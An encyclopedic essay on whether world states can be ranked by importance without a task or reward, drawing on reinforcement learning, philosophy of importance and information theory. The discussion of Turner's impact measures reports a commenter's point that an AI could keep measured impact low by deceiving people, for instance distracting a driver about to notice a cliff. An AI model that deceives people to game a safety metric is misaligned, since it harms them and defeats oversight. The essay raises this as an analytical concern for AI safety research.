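# Whether the importance of world states can be defined without a task or a reward

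## What the question asks

A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next, given the present situation and an action. Researchers in artificial intelligence build such models so that an agent, such as a robot or a program, can work out the consequences of an action before taking it. An agent can learn a world model without a goal, just by acting and observing what follows. It is less clear whether such a model could also rank situations by how much they matter, or whether a situation can matter only to something with aims. Philosophers debate the more general question of whether anything can be important without being important to someone.

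The question is whether facts about a world's structure can determine which of its states are important, without an aim such as a task or a reward. Suppose a model perfectly predicts the position of every door, person and speck of dust in a building from their positions a moment earlier. It predicts the fire exit and a dust mote under the stairs equally well, but most people would say the exit matters more, probably because they would want to escape a fire. That wish is an aim, not a prediction of where anything will go. Someone might reply that the exit matters more even without the wish, because many paths through the building pass through the exit and none passes through the mote, which is a fact about the building.

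### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. At each time step, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a number r, the reward.

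A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, at the model's level of detail. "Complete" means that the state has the Markov property. It includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, so the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto write the environment's behaviour as one function, p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of landing in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. Summing over all possible rewards gives the transition probabilities, p(s′ | s, a), which don't include reward. The question is how much of a state's importance can be defined from these transition probabilities alone.

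The reward function assigns a number to each state or transition, and the agent tries to accumulate as much reward as it can. A robot in a maze might get −1 for every step before it escapes, and a robot that collects empty cans might get +1 per can. Sutton and Barto adopt the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of such a signal. They treat reward as external to the agent even when the agent's own body computes it, because reward "defines the task facing the agent". A task, then, is a reward function or goal given to an agent in an environment.

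Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each further step of delay, and the value function gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state:

v(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

The expectation depends on how the agent acts as well as on where it starts. In one of the textbook's examples, an agent wanders at random on a five-by-five grid with γ = 0.9 and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving square A gives the agent 10 points but moves it near the bottom edge, where bumps are likely, so the value of A is only 8.8. Leaving square B gives 5 points and moves the agent to a square where bumps are less likely, so the value of B is 5.3.

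The value function doesn't measure importance, because it ranks states from bad to good. A cliff edge can have a very low value and still deserve more attention than most of the meadow around it. A more serious problem is that value comes only from reward. If every reward is zero, every state has a value of zero, however intricate the transitions are. If every reward is the same constant c and the interaction never ends, every state has a value of c/(1 − γ). In both cases all states have the same value, so value can't rank them.

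### Models learned without a task

A world model approximates the transition part, p(s′ | s, a), and is appealing because it remains valid when the reward changes. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a new task requires a new reward function and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) learned again from scratch. An agent with a world model can keep its knowledge of how the environment works and plan for the new goal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses separate symbols for the environment and the task, and lets only the reward depend on the task.

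States and rewards have separate symbols, but an aim may already have influenced which distinctions someone chose to include in the model, well before any reward was defined. Zhu observes that a model need only reproduce the properties of reality that bear on its purpose, and Sutton and Barto allow a state to be "anything we can know that might be useful" in making decisions.

A task-free model or measure is one that an agent learns, or a researcher defines, without any task or external reward. Engineers sometimes use the word in a weaker sense. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), a task-free agent receives no labels telling it which task it is in or when one ends, but it may still have objectives. The stronger sense, with no objective at all, makes the question hard.

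A grounded model is one that an agent learns from its own observations and actions, not from labels or text alone. Without this restriction, a model could get its ranking of what matters from human writing, and the ranking would then depend indirectly on human aims. For example, writing about buildings mentions fire exits far more often than particular dust motes, so a model trained on enough of it could rank the exit first by copying the writers' concerns.

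### Importance, relevance and meaning

People use "relevance", "importance" and "meaning" almost interchangeably, and arguments about task-free importance often switch between them. A piece of information is relevant when it bears on a given question, choice or aim. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a logo printed on a cup, which is irrelevant to predicting whether the cup will spill but may be essential to identifying the chemical inside. Importance is the degree to which a state deserves attention, memory or effort compared with other states. Meaning is what a state or signal signifies for a particular system, as distinct from everything it correlates with. The smell of smoke correlates with fire, barbecues and the time of year, but for an animal in dry grass it signifies a need to run.

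What is relevant in a state depends on the task. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) measure this dependence in *Not All Errors Matter*, using an eight-by-eight grid with a wall down the middle and a single door in the wall. The agent has to fetch a key, open the door and reach a goal on the far side within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six are relevant to the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent carries the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are distractions, including a colour that stays the same for a whole episode and a bit that flips at every step.

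The experimenters then added controlled amounts of noise to the true rules of this world, so they knew where each resulting model was wrong. Two of the models had almost the same total prediction error, 0.151 and 0.152. The model with all its noise on the distractions reached the goal in 97% of episodes, while the one with most of its noise on the six useful numbers reached it in 37%. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the useful numbers alone.

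In a changed version of the task, the colour determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard that ended the episode. A model with noise on the colour, which had succeeded 97% of the time at the original task, fell to 82%. A model with comparable noise on the flipping bit stayed at 97%. The noise in each model was the same as before, but the colour had become useful because the rewards had changed.

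The result is cleaner than most in this area because Wang and colleagues knew in advance which numbers were useful. They measured each number's usefulness by changing it alone and recording how much the best achievable value changed, which requires a reward function. Their attempt to estimate the weights from data instead failed, and neither kind of error reliably ranked the seven models in their set that had learned from experience. The experiment therefore supports the claim that relevance depends on the task. It leaves open whether importance does too, since a state might deserve some attention for reasons that no single task supplies.

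### Two rooms and a lamp

A smaller world of the same general shape, with seven places, makes it possible to compare proposals by hand. The left room contains L1, L2 and L3, and the right room contains R1, R2 and R3. Places in the same room are all adjacent to one another. A door D, which is also a place where the agent can stand, joins L3 to R1.

```
L1             R2
| \           / |
|  L3 - D - R1  |
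| /           \ |
L2             R3
```

At each step the agent stays where it is or moves to an adjacent place, and the move always succeeds. A lamp, visible only at L1, is red or green with equal probability at each step, regardless of its previous colour or the agent's actions. A full description specifies the agent's place and the lamp's colour, so there are fourteen states, but a model without the lamp would have only seven.

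A perfect world model of the two rooms is easy to write down. Moving from L3 towards D leads to D, and the lamp is equally likely to be either colour next. The model includes no reward, and different rewards would make very different things matter. An agent that starts on the left needs to know about the door if the reward is at R3, but not if it is at L2. If staying at L1 earns a point when the lamp is green and loses a point when it is red, the agent needs to watch the lamp, even though its colour is random. The question is whether, without any reward, D deserves more attention than L2, and whether the lamp deserves any.

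### Four ways of doing without a task

"Without reference to a task" can mean several things, and much apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

The weakest requirement is that the ranking of states should not depend only on the agent's current task. For example, a delivery robot might learn about its building while carrying parcels and then be reassigned to inspect windows. If its ranking of which corridors to map carefully still applies after the change, the ranking meets this requirement, even if other tasks shaped it. Oh's reusable world model is the natural starting point, since the robot keeps its knowledge of the building and only the goal is new.

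A researcher can go further and define importance over a range of tasks instead of a single one. Zhu defines the objective of a generalist agent similarly, as the expected reward averaged over many environments and tasks. States could also be ranked by how much they matter on average, but the ranking would depend on how the tasks are weighted. In the two rooms, the door will rank higher if most of the tasks involve crossing from one side to the other, and L1 will if the tasks are bets on the lamp.

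One can also try to define importance without an outside task but still in terms of the agent's body, knowledge or need to survive. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) distinguishes objectives defined without reference to the agent, which anyone could apply to any agent, from objectives that derive from the agent's own condition. The main example is an agent that seeks goals at which it will do better than it currently estimates. Such an agent has a reason to reach the end of a maze, but no reason to return once its estimate matches its performance. Two agents with different estimates would care about different parts of the same maze.

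Intrinsic rewards are rewards that an agent computes from its own knowledge or abilities, and it is debatable whether they require a task. Gershman himself points out that one can redraw the line between agent and environment so that hunger is part of the environment, and then handle it with an ordinary reward function. A critic can say that a need is just a task that nobody assigned. A defender can answer that the source of the aim matters, because nobody has to choose a need and program it into the agent.

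The strictest reading removes the agent as well, so the ranking has to come from the structure of the world. For example, D might matter because it is the only link between two clusters of places. The corresponding view in philosophy is that importance is causal impact alone, which Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, contrasts with the view that importance is a difference to value. This reading has a technical problem, because the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) include actions, and actions belong to an agent with a particular body. The fire exit is a way out only for things that can walk and push a bar. Zhu avoids the problem by assuming a single fixed body, and notes that otherwise the dynamics would vary with the body too. A ranking without an agent would have to leave out the actions or find some neutral way to average over them.

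The answer can be yes on one of these readings and no on another. Someone can consistently hold that the door matters for most errands anyone would run in the two rooms, but that nothing there would matter if nobody ever ran an errand. Evidence about a hundred tasks does not settle what matters in a world with no tasks. People keep looking for a ranking based on the structure of the world alone because it would stay the same whatever the task.

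### Why engineers ask

The question matters in practice because every real model has to leave something out. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines a world model as a finite-resource approximation to the way the physical world changes. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that a lifelike image of the future may be mostly irrelevant to the choice at hand, while a compact prediction may hide the one factor that decides whether an action is safe. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), Ha and Schmidhuber had already warned that a visual model trained without a task can keep useless detail and miss what successful behaviour depends on.

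Designers who know an agent's task can use it to decide what information the agent should keep, but often they don't know the task. Meinert and colleagues describe an agent that lives one continuous life with limited memory and computing power. Its rewards may be rare or late, and nobody can list its future objectives in advance. The researchers want such an agent to acquire knowledge before any reward makes it useful, and to choose what to preserve and what to discard. It therefore needs a standard for choosing that it can apply before any reward arrives.

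When reward is scarce, an agent can learn to forecast which states it will visit, which gives it something to learn from at every step. In the two rooms, however, the forecast would include both the lamp's colours and the door, without showing that the agent can use the door but cannot influence the lamp. Weighting the forecast by reward would favour what the agent can achieve over what merely happens, but the weighting would then depend on a task again. The question is whether the state space has natural variables that an agent could use to weight states without reward, perhaps the size of the change an action makes or the spread of outcomes across the available actions.

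## Whether importance is a difference made to something valued

A thing that changes nothing can hardly matter, but a measure of importance also needs some way to tell which changes count. In the two rooms, closing the door would cut the left room off from the right, while losing L2 would leave every other place within reach. The lamp makes a difference too, because it changes colour every second step on average, so the complete state keeps changing even while the agent stands still at R3. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued, in *Taking Ourselves Seriously & Getting It Right* (2004), that only what people care about can settle which changes count.

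### Frankfurt's regress

The argument takes up a few lines of a lecture. Step by step, it runs as follows:

1. A thing is important only if it makes a difference. If everything would be exactly the same without it, it doesn't matter.
2. Making a difference isn't enough. Everything makes countless differences, and many of them are trivial.
3. So a thing is important only if it makes an important difference.
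4. The same is true of that difference, and of the next, without end, unless something other than importance stops the regress.
5. Only what people care about can stop it.

Frankfurt concludes that importance is "never inherent". The two rooms illustrate the regress. The door matters because an agent at L3 can't get to R1 without it, and getting to R1 matters because R1 leads to R3. With only the map, we can explain why R3 matters only by naming more places. The regress ends if the agent wants to be at R3.

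For Frankfurt, to care about something is to want it and also to want to go on wanting it, at least until one has it. Someone who feels like flicking away a crumb, but would be content to lose the urge, doesn't care about it in this sense. His view is therefore a strict form of desire-dependence, in which idle wants make nothing important. People also can't simply choose what to care about. Parents, for example, don't decide to love their children, and they often couldn't stop if they tried.

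Things can also be important to people who have never heard of them. The ancient Greeks knew nothing about vitamins, but they cared about health, and health requires vitamins. Frankfurt can therefore allow that people are ignorant of much that matters to them, as long as it ultimately affects something they do care about.

Frankfurt's earlier essay "The Importance of What We Care About", which Liu (2019) quotes in the newspaper column *What matters, and why?*, distinguishes two ways a thing can be important to a person. Its importance may have nothing to do with whether he cares about it, or it may become important to him "just because he does care about it". The vitamin example shows how this fits with the later lectures. Vitamins mattered to the Greeks whether or not they cared about vitamins but, according to Frankfurt, only because they cared about health. Liu goes further than the lectures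 allow and counts food, shelter and the threat of a climate catastrophe as important whether or not anyone cares about them.

The other half of the distinction is the claim that caring makes things important. Who wins a baseball batting title is important to a fan who cares about it, and probably not to anyone else. The encyclopaedia article *Harry Frankfurt* on doc.surf explains that, for Frankfurt, caring about a thing creates a need, so the thing can then affect how well the person's life goes, even if it couldn't before.

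### Testing the last step

The claim that caring about something is enough to make it important to a person is different from the claim that nothing is important without caring. The regress supports only the second claim, and critics have attacked both.

Yitzhak Benbaji calls the claim that caring about something is enough to make it important the Care-Importance Principle. In *The Moral. The Personal, and the Importance of What We Care About* (2002), he accepts that caring may make a thing important, but objects that it can also blind a person to what is really important to him. The doc.surf article mentions his example of someone who follows a charlatan, believing that the charlatan will make his life better. On Benbaji's view, caring of this kind doesn't make anything important and only strengthens a false belief.

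Frankfurt can answer some of these cases. If the follower cares about the charlatan only as a route to health, Frankfurt can say that the charlatan is useless for what the follower really cares about. This answer doesn't work if the follower has come to love the charlatan for his own sake, because Frankfurt then has to accept that the charlatan is important to the follower. Anyone who denies this must appeal to something else, most obviously the follower's well-being. But if well-being can override caring, importance depends on what is good for a person and not only on what he cares about.

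The claim that caring is necessary rests on the fifth step, for which Frankfurt gives little argument. Suikkanen, in *The Possibility of Love Independent Reasons*, objects that Frankfurt moves from how people recognise importance to what importance is. Frankfurt starts by observing that we can't know whether something is important until we can tell which differences are important, and concludes that nothing is important apart from what people care about.

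Suikkanen uses a parallel argument about belief to show the gap between what people care about and what is important. Some Japanese soldiers on Pacific islands believed until the early 1970s that the Second World War was still being fought, and dismissed all evidence to the contrary as enemy propaganda. Judged by their existing beliefs, the evidence was worthless, yet it was a good reason to change their minds. If existing beliefs don't determine what counts as evidence, then what people already care about may not determine what counts as important.

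One can repair the regress argument by leaving knowledge out of it. If a thing's importance comes entirely from the importance of the difference it makes, and so on down the chain, then nothing in the chain has importance of its own to pass on, so something has to stop the regress. The repaired argument still doesn't show that the stopping point must be what someone actually cares about. Suikkanen suggests several other standards, including what the person would care about if better informed, whether the things she cares about are worth caring about, and whether caring about them leads to a flourishing life.

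Frankfurt could accept the standard of better-informed caring, because importance would still depend on attitudes. He says in a footnote to the lectures that his account could easily absorb a change of this sort. The standards of worth and flourishing threaten his account more, because they don't obviously depend on attitudes and the regress doesn't rule them out.

He has a separate reason to distrust value as the stopping point. People reasonably take no interest in many things they recognise as valuable, because those things don't fit into their lives. This is true, but it is about what is important *to* a particular person, and there may be another kind of importance.

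### Important to someone, and simply important

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams uses a stamp collector called Henry to distinguish what is important to someone from what is simply important. Finding the stamp that completes his collection may be more important to Henry than anything else, but even he can see that the stamp is not, simply, important. Williams thinks people should find some things important that are simply important, along with many that aren't, and be able to tell the difference.

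Williams doesn't say what being simply important consists in, but he does rule out some readings. It doesn't mean important to the universe, since "in that sense, nothing is important", or whatever most human beings find important or ought to find important. He doubts that anyone can give an account beyond dispute, because people's explanations reflect what they themselves find important. A ranking of states that came from the structure of the world alone, with no agent in it, would look a lot like importance to the universe, which Williams dismisses without argument.

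Williams also separates importance from deliberative priority, which is the weight a consideration has when someone decides what to do. Many important things are beyond anyone's power to change. A comet that nobody can deflect might matter a great deal and still have no place in a sensible person's plans. Something can therefore be important without being useful for making decisions, even for an agent that knows exactly what it values.

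### Making a difference to value

Kahane agrees that importance requires making a difference and that many differences are trivial, but he stops the regress at intrinsic value, the value something has in itself rather than for what it leads to. On his Value Impact view, a thing's importance in a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the total intrinsic value there, compared with other things in the domain. The more difference it makes, the more attention and concern it merits.

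Importance depends on the domain. A slip of the tongue that offends a client can be very important to a career but of no interest to a historian. Importance also depends on how something compares with other things. Ben Jonson would have been a more important figure in English literature if Shakespeare had died young, even if Jonson had written the same plays and influenced the same people. Importance therefore differs from value. The slip may matter less in itself than a headache but be far more important because of its effects.

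Causal impact is not sufficient for importance, contrary to the rival view that the two are the same. Kahane imagines a device that can change the orbits of countless planets in distant galaxies. Nothing lives on the planets or ever could, and nothing gets better or worse whichever way they move. The device would give its owners vast causal power, but using it would be pointless.

Kahane argues that causal effects aren't necessary for importance either. A short period of terrible suffering at the end of a pleasant life has no effect on the years before it, yet it can greatly change how good the life was as a whole. He also gives the example of Kafka, who asked his friend Max Brod to destroy his work. Brod refused, and Kafka became one of the most influential writers of the twentieth century. Kahane says that if Brod had obeyed, Kafka would still have written landmarks of European literature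 and been an extraordinarily important literary figure, although nobody would have known it.

The example of suffering is more convincing, but it doesn't separate value from desire, since the person suffering presumably wants it to stop. The Kafka example does, because in the version where Brod obeys, nobody reads the books or cares about them, and the author himself wanted them gone. If they are important anyway, desire-dependence is false. But someone who thinks an unread novel has no value will not accept the example, and could say that the books *would have been* important if they had survived.

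People also call things important without implying that anything is valuable. Studying is important for passing an exam, and a cogwheel is important for a clock to work. Kahane regards this as a descriptive use of the word. Something might be important for counting blades of grass, but that gives nobody a reason to pay attention to it unless they already want to count grass. Similarly, the door in the two rooms is important for crossing from left to right, which is a fact about the layout. On Kahane's view, that fact alone gives no reason to attend to the door more than to L2.

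### Importance as a share of what matters

Lovett and Riedener (2019), in *On Keeping Things in Proportion*, define a thing's importance as the most that anyone may fittingly care about it. On their view, a person who cares more than anything about a long-gone sporting victory is making a mistake, because the victory doesn't merit so much concern. For Frankfurt, by contrast, the person's caring makes the victory important to him.

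They propose a formula for how much concern a thing merits:

I(f) = NM(f) / NM(U)

Here f is a fact, U is the whole universe, and NM stands for "normative mass", the amount of whatever matters in itself, such as joy, suffering or perhaps beauty. Importance is a share of the universe's total normative mass. Joy and suffering both add to the mass, so the formula, unlike a value function, can rank a terrible event as high as a wonderful one.

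Lovett and Riedener derive the formula from the limits of human feeling. Suppose that only two facts in the world matter, that the first has three times the mass of the second, and that a person's total capacity for caring is 1. If she has to care about things in proportion to their mass, she can give at most 3/4 to the first fact and 1/4 to the second. Adding a third fact with as much mass as the other two combined lowers these limits to 3/8 and 1/8. If she exceeded the limit for one fact, she could not care proportionately about all the rest. The final premise is that people ought not to do what guarantees that they will break some obligation.

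The formula has the strange consequence that a headache in a world where almost nothing else happens is more important than a murder in a world full of joys and sufferings. Lovett and Riedener accept this, though many people will see it as a reason to reject the formula. Dividing everything in a world by the same total doesn't change how things rank within that world, but it adds a rule for sharing out a limited capacity, which is also the problem facing an agent with limited memory.

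If nothing in a world matters, the total is zero and the formula is undefined. Lovett and Riedener doubt that such a world is possible, because even in a lifeless universe it would matter that there could have been intelligent life. If such a world is possible, they are willing to stipulate that everything in it has zero importance. The two rooms would be an example if they were the whole world and contained no joy, suffering or anything else of value. The door and L2 would then be tied, because both would have zero importance or neither would have a defined importance. The value function also produced a tie when every reward was zero.

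Lovett and Riedener also consider a version in which mass depends on the point of view, so that your wine collection weighs more for you than for me. This is closer to Frankfurt's view, but the extra weight comes from the part the collection plays in your own joys and sufferings. *Touching the Good* (2025) gives an account of what is significant to a particular person. In their example, your neighbour Lynn, whom you have known nearly all your life, has to run a household and a business alone after her partner's car accident. You care much more about her troubles than about those of thousands of strangers in the same position. Lovett and Riedener explain the difference by contact with value, which means that something is significant to you when a value is manifest in your life, or your life in it. If they are right, there is another explanation for Frankfurt's observation that people reasonably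 ignore many valuable things, since those values may not be part of their lives.

All of these arguments support value-dependence. On Kahane's account, and on Lovett and Riedener's, something must be valuable before anything can be important, but nobody has to want it. To get desire-dependence, we would also have to assume that things are valuable only because someone wants them. Kahane's argument doesn't settle whether that is true. He assumes, as nearly everyone does, that life on Earth has intrinsic value, and he leaves the details to different theories of value.

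### Pebbles, stars and ontological crises

Alex Turner came to a conclusion much closer to Frankfurt's while working on a practical problem. Researchers in AI safety want agents that can carry out a task without doing great damage, so they need a measure of how large an action's impact is. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), part of the series *Reframing Impact*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argues that an event has an impact on an agent when it changes the agent's ability to get what it wants, which he calls attainable utility. He rejects the obvious assumption that impact is a change in the state of the world.

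In one of the series' thought experiments, a robot called XYZ lives on a distant planet whose inhabitants value collections of pebbles. One day all the pebbles turn into blocks of obsidian, which every inhabitant knows to be worthless. XYZ has lost everything that mattered to it. A human hearing the news would find it odd and perhaps interesting. The physical change is the same for both, so its size can't explain why it matters so much more to XYZ. Some events, such as an asteroid strike, are bad for nearly any agent in the way, whatever it wants. Turner calls this objective impact.

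Turner also imagines someone jumbling up stars that nobody can ever reach. The state of the universe changes enormously, but the change makes no difference to us. He grants that something has to be physically different for an event to feel like a big deal, but says that not every physical difference feels like one. These claims are the first two steps of Frankfurt's regress.

His last thought experiment concerns ontology, the kinds of things a person thinks the world contains. Suppose you forgot what everything is made of, and then received a $20,000 bonus. Turner predicts that the bonus would feel just as significant as it would have otherwise, so the feeling can't depend on a detailed description of the world. But people sometimes have an ontological crisis, in which they learn that the world consists of particles and wonder whether love can exist. Turner had one himself, and remembers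 that until the crisis passed, he didn't know what was a big deal. He argues that the crisis should not have affected his sense of importance if that sense came from a fixed function of the world's state. He thinks it faltered because he could no longer connect his new picture of the world with the things he valued.

Turner concludes that impact happens to agents and not to the world. The ontological crisis is weak evidence for this, since it rests on one person's memory and a prediction about how a bonus would feel. Even if we accept that evidence, it doesn't favour desires over values, because if Kahane is right, someone who no longer knew what was valuable would be just as unsure about what was important.

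The unreachable stars don't separate the two views either. They are much like Kahane's lifeless planets, and he would agree that jumbling them is unimportant because no value is at stake. The pebbles are a better test. Suppose that XYZ has goals but no feelings, and that only feeling creatures and their lives have intrinsic value. Losing the pebbles then removes no intrinsic value from the world, and on Kahane's view they were important only in the sense that something can be important for counting grass. Turner would still call the loss a catastrophe for XYZ. Now suppose that people are being tortured on a planet that no one else can reach, and that everyone elsewhere cares only about pebbles. Turner can say that this is terrible for the victims but doesn't matter to the pebble hoarders. Kahane can add that the hoarders are ignoring something important.

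The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Turner is mostly answering a different question. He recommends replacing "what things are impactful?" with "why do I think things are impactful?", and he tells one commenter that his theory is descriptive. In Williams's terms, the theory explains why people find things important. It could be completely right about Henry and his stamp without showing that nothing is, simply, important.

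In a comment on Turner's post, johnswentworth points out that people value things in their own model of the world, and that these things may not exist. Someone who believes in ghosts may want the ghosts to be happy. If impact is a change in how well that person *expects* things to go, an AI could keep its impact low by deceiving them. If impact is a change in how well things really go for the ghosts, it is unclear what that could mean. Turner agreed, and added that distracting a driver who is about to realise she is heading for a cliff would keep her expectations high. Benbaji's objection to Frankfurt raises the same difficulty, since what people care about can rest on false beliefs.

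Another commenter, riceissa, noted that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to work out its impact on people, whereas a change in the state seems easier to calculate. This helps explain why engineers would like the state to be the right thing to measure, though it doesn't show that it is.

Ricardo Meneghin questioned the example of the stars. He wrote that jumbling them is a huge change only if one compares complete descriptions of the universe, which real agents don't do. In his view, a useful agent gives no weight to the air it pushes aside and may give a great deal to human beings, so the amount of change in the agent's own representation might be a good measure of impact. He is right that a change has no definite size until someone chooses a way to describe the world. But he says the agent ignores the air because the air doesn't affect its utility, so the agent's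 goals have already shaped the description.

In a comment, Kaj Sotala suggests how this could happen. A pile of money could lie fifty steps in front of you, behind you, or to your left or right. These are different states, but in all of them you can walk over and take the money, so you form a single concept for them, "within reach". Money on the Moon and money near Alpha Centauri both count as "unreachable", so moving the pile trillions of miles from one to the other seems to change nothing. A measure of change based on these concepts would match most people's sense of what matters, because the concepts already group states by what someone can get from them.

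## Whether a description of the world ranks its own distinctions

A ranking that didn't depend on anyone's wants would need a description of the world that doesn't already include concepts such as "within reach". But every description groups some situations together and separates others. In a model of the two rooms that leaves out the lamp, the lamp being red and the lamp being green are the same state, and in a coarser model the whole left room might be one place. If logic or the world itself gives a reason to prefer some of these groupings over others, a ranking could be based on that.

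### The ugly duckling theorem

If every possible property counts, any two things have exactly as much in common as any other two, so things can't be grouped by how much they have in common. Satosi Watanabe proved this in the 1960s and called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it would make an ugly duckling and a swan as similar as two swans.

The proof is a matter of counting. Treat a property as the set of things that have it, so that being in the left room is the set {L1, L2, L3}. To build a set out of n things, we decide for each thing whether it is in or out, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets. Now choose any two things, a and b, and count the sets that contain both. Those two have to be in, while each of the other n − 2 things can be in or out, so the number of shared properties is

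2 × 2 × … × 2 (n − 2 times) = 2ⁿ⁻²

Of the 2ⁿ sets that can be formed from n things, 2ⁿ⁻² contain both a and b, 2ⁿ⁻² contain a but not b, 2ⁿ⁻² contain b but not a, and 2ⁿ⁻² contain neither. These counts are the same whichever two things we choose as a and b.

The seven places in the two rooms form 128 sets, each of which is a property. The neighbours L1 and L2 share 32 of these properties, and so do L1 and R3, the two places farthest apart. Each place belongs to 64 sets, so the door has no more properties than L2. Adding the lamp gives fourteen states and 16,384 properties, and any two states still share the same number, 4,096.

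Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, gives a version of the proof that starts from descriptions instead of sets. Suppose we begin with a few ordinary descriptions, such as "in the left room" and "next to the door", and combine them with "and", "or" and "not". Once we have enough descriptions to tell all seven places apart, we can single out each place and then join places with "or" to get all 128 sets. It seems unfair to count most of these sets, such as {L2, D, R3}, alongside "in the left room", because nobody has a word for them, but they can all be built from ordinary descriptions.

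The theorem is only about counting, though, and doesn't cover how the places are connected. The connections do set the door apart, because D is the only place that would stay where it was if we swapped the two rooms, as in a mirror. But being unique doesn't make a place important. L1 is unique too, because it is the only place with a view of the lamp. To conclude that D matters more, we would have to know which kinds of uniqueness count, and this is where Frankfurt brought in caring.

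### Goodman on similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the counting argument famous in his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity". He also considers adding up the *importance* of the properties two things share, rather than their number, but rejects this as a foundation because importance varies with context and interests. For example, which bags at an airport are most alike depends on who is comparing them. A bystander may notice their shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about whose they are and where they are going.

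Similarity depends on a prior ranking of properties. This is a problem for deriving importance from a description, because similarity was meant to supply the categories that would help rank the states.

Goodman finds the same difficulty in prediction. The future will certainly resemble the past in some way, but we can't tell from that which way. A straight line and a wavy line can pass through the same points on a graph and give different predictions for the next one. His best-known example is the invented colour "grue", which applies to green things that someone examines before a certain date and to blue things that no one examines before then. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) proves a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

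A world model needs some bias towards certain patterns before it can learn from experience, but this doesn't mean it needs a goal. A bias towards straight lines may just be a bias towards simplicity, which doesn't involve preferring one state of the world over another.

People's judgements of similarity depend on context. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, in *Respects for Similarity*, describe an experiment in which people rated a snake and a raccoon as much more alike when the experimenter mentioned pets. In another study they discuss, infants of 10 to 12 months generalised from one cup to another by overall similarity. After the infants had seen that the bottom of a cup helps it hold things, they went by the bottom instead. Medin and colleagues argue that such shifts are systematic enough for similarity to remain a useful idea in psychology. Even the infants' original sense of overall similarity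 may not be a neutral starting point, since evolution could have shaped it because it helped their ancestors survive.

### Choosing what to throw away

The same problem arises in information theory when data is compressed. If a compressed copy has to leave something out, some rule must determine which losses are acceptable. In rate-distortion theory, the standard theory, this rule is a distortion function d(x, x̃), which measures how bad it is to replace the original x with the copy x̃. The theory then gives the smallest number of bits that keeps the average distortion below a chosen limit. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, point out that the theory doesn't supply the distortion function, and that choosing one arbitrarily means choosing arbitrarily which features are relevant.

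In the two-room example, suppose that all fourteen states are equally likely, and that an agent can store one bit about the current state and must later guess the state from that bit. If every wrong guess is equally bad, it makes no difference what the bit records. The agent has one guess for each value of the bit, so it will be right about two states out of fourteen. This is true whether the bit records the lamp's colour, the agent's presence at the door, or membership of some set with no name. One choice of bit is better than another only when some mistakes are worse than others. For example, if the only bad mistake is getting the colour wrong, the bit should record the colour.

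Tishby and colleagues replace the distortion function with a second variable, Y, and define the relevant information in X as whatever X reveals about Y. Their method, the information bottleneck, looks for the compressed version X̃ that minimises

I(X̃; X) − β I(X̃; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. The first term measures how much detail is kept, and the second measures how well that detail predicts Y. The number β sets how much weight prediction gets relative to compression. At β = 0 the best compression lumps everything together, and as β grows it keeps finer detail. A distortion measure then follows from the mathematics. Two values of X are close if they lead to similar predictions about Y, so merging them loses little information about Y.

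This approach still requires a choice, but of Y instead of the distortion function. For recorded speech, Y could be the transcript or the speaker's identity, and the same recording would compress very differently in each case. In some learned models, Y is future reward, so they keep only what planning needs, and importance again depends on a task.

Y could also be the agent's own future, which requires no task. Suppose the agent wanders at random through the two rooms, and at each step is equally likely to stay put or move to any adjacent place. From either L1 or L2, its next place is L1, L2 or L3, each with probability 1/3. A compression that keeps everything relevant to the next state can therefore merge L1 with L2 and, likewise, R2 with R3. It can also drop the lamp, because the lamp's present colour doesn't help predict its next one. That leaves five groups: {L1, L2}, L3, D, R1 and {R2,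 R3}. This result looks sensible and doesn't depend on a reward. The method also ranks distinctions by how many bits each contributes to the prediction.

The ranking goes wrong when the lamp becomes predictable. If the lamp alternated between red and green, knowing its present colour would give the agent one full bit about the next state. In the long run, knowing whether the agent was in the left room, in the right room or at the door would give only about 0.94 bits. This measure would therefore rank the lamp's colour as more worth remembering than the agent's location, even though the lamp would still affect nothing else in the building. Using the future as Y avoids the need for a task, but only by treating every predictable bit as equally valuable.

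### States made out of goals

So far, people have used goals to choose among ways of dividing the world. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, go further and propose that an agent's states come from its goals in the first place. They call these telic states, from the Greek *telos*, meaning end or purpose.

Their definition starts with an experience, which is a finite sequence of observations and actions:

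h = o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ

Because chance plays a part, an agent's way of acting determines only how likely each experience is, so the definition uses probability distributions over experiences. A goal g is a preference ordering of these distributions. Two distributions A and B are equivalent, written A ∼ B, if each is at least as good as the other by the standard of g. A telic state is a class of distributions that are all equivalent to one another. If Δ(H) is the set of all distributions over experiences, the full set of telic states is

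S_g = Δ(H) / ∼

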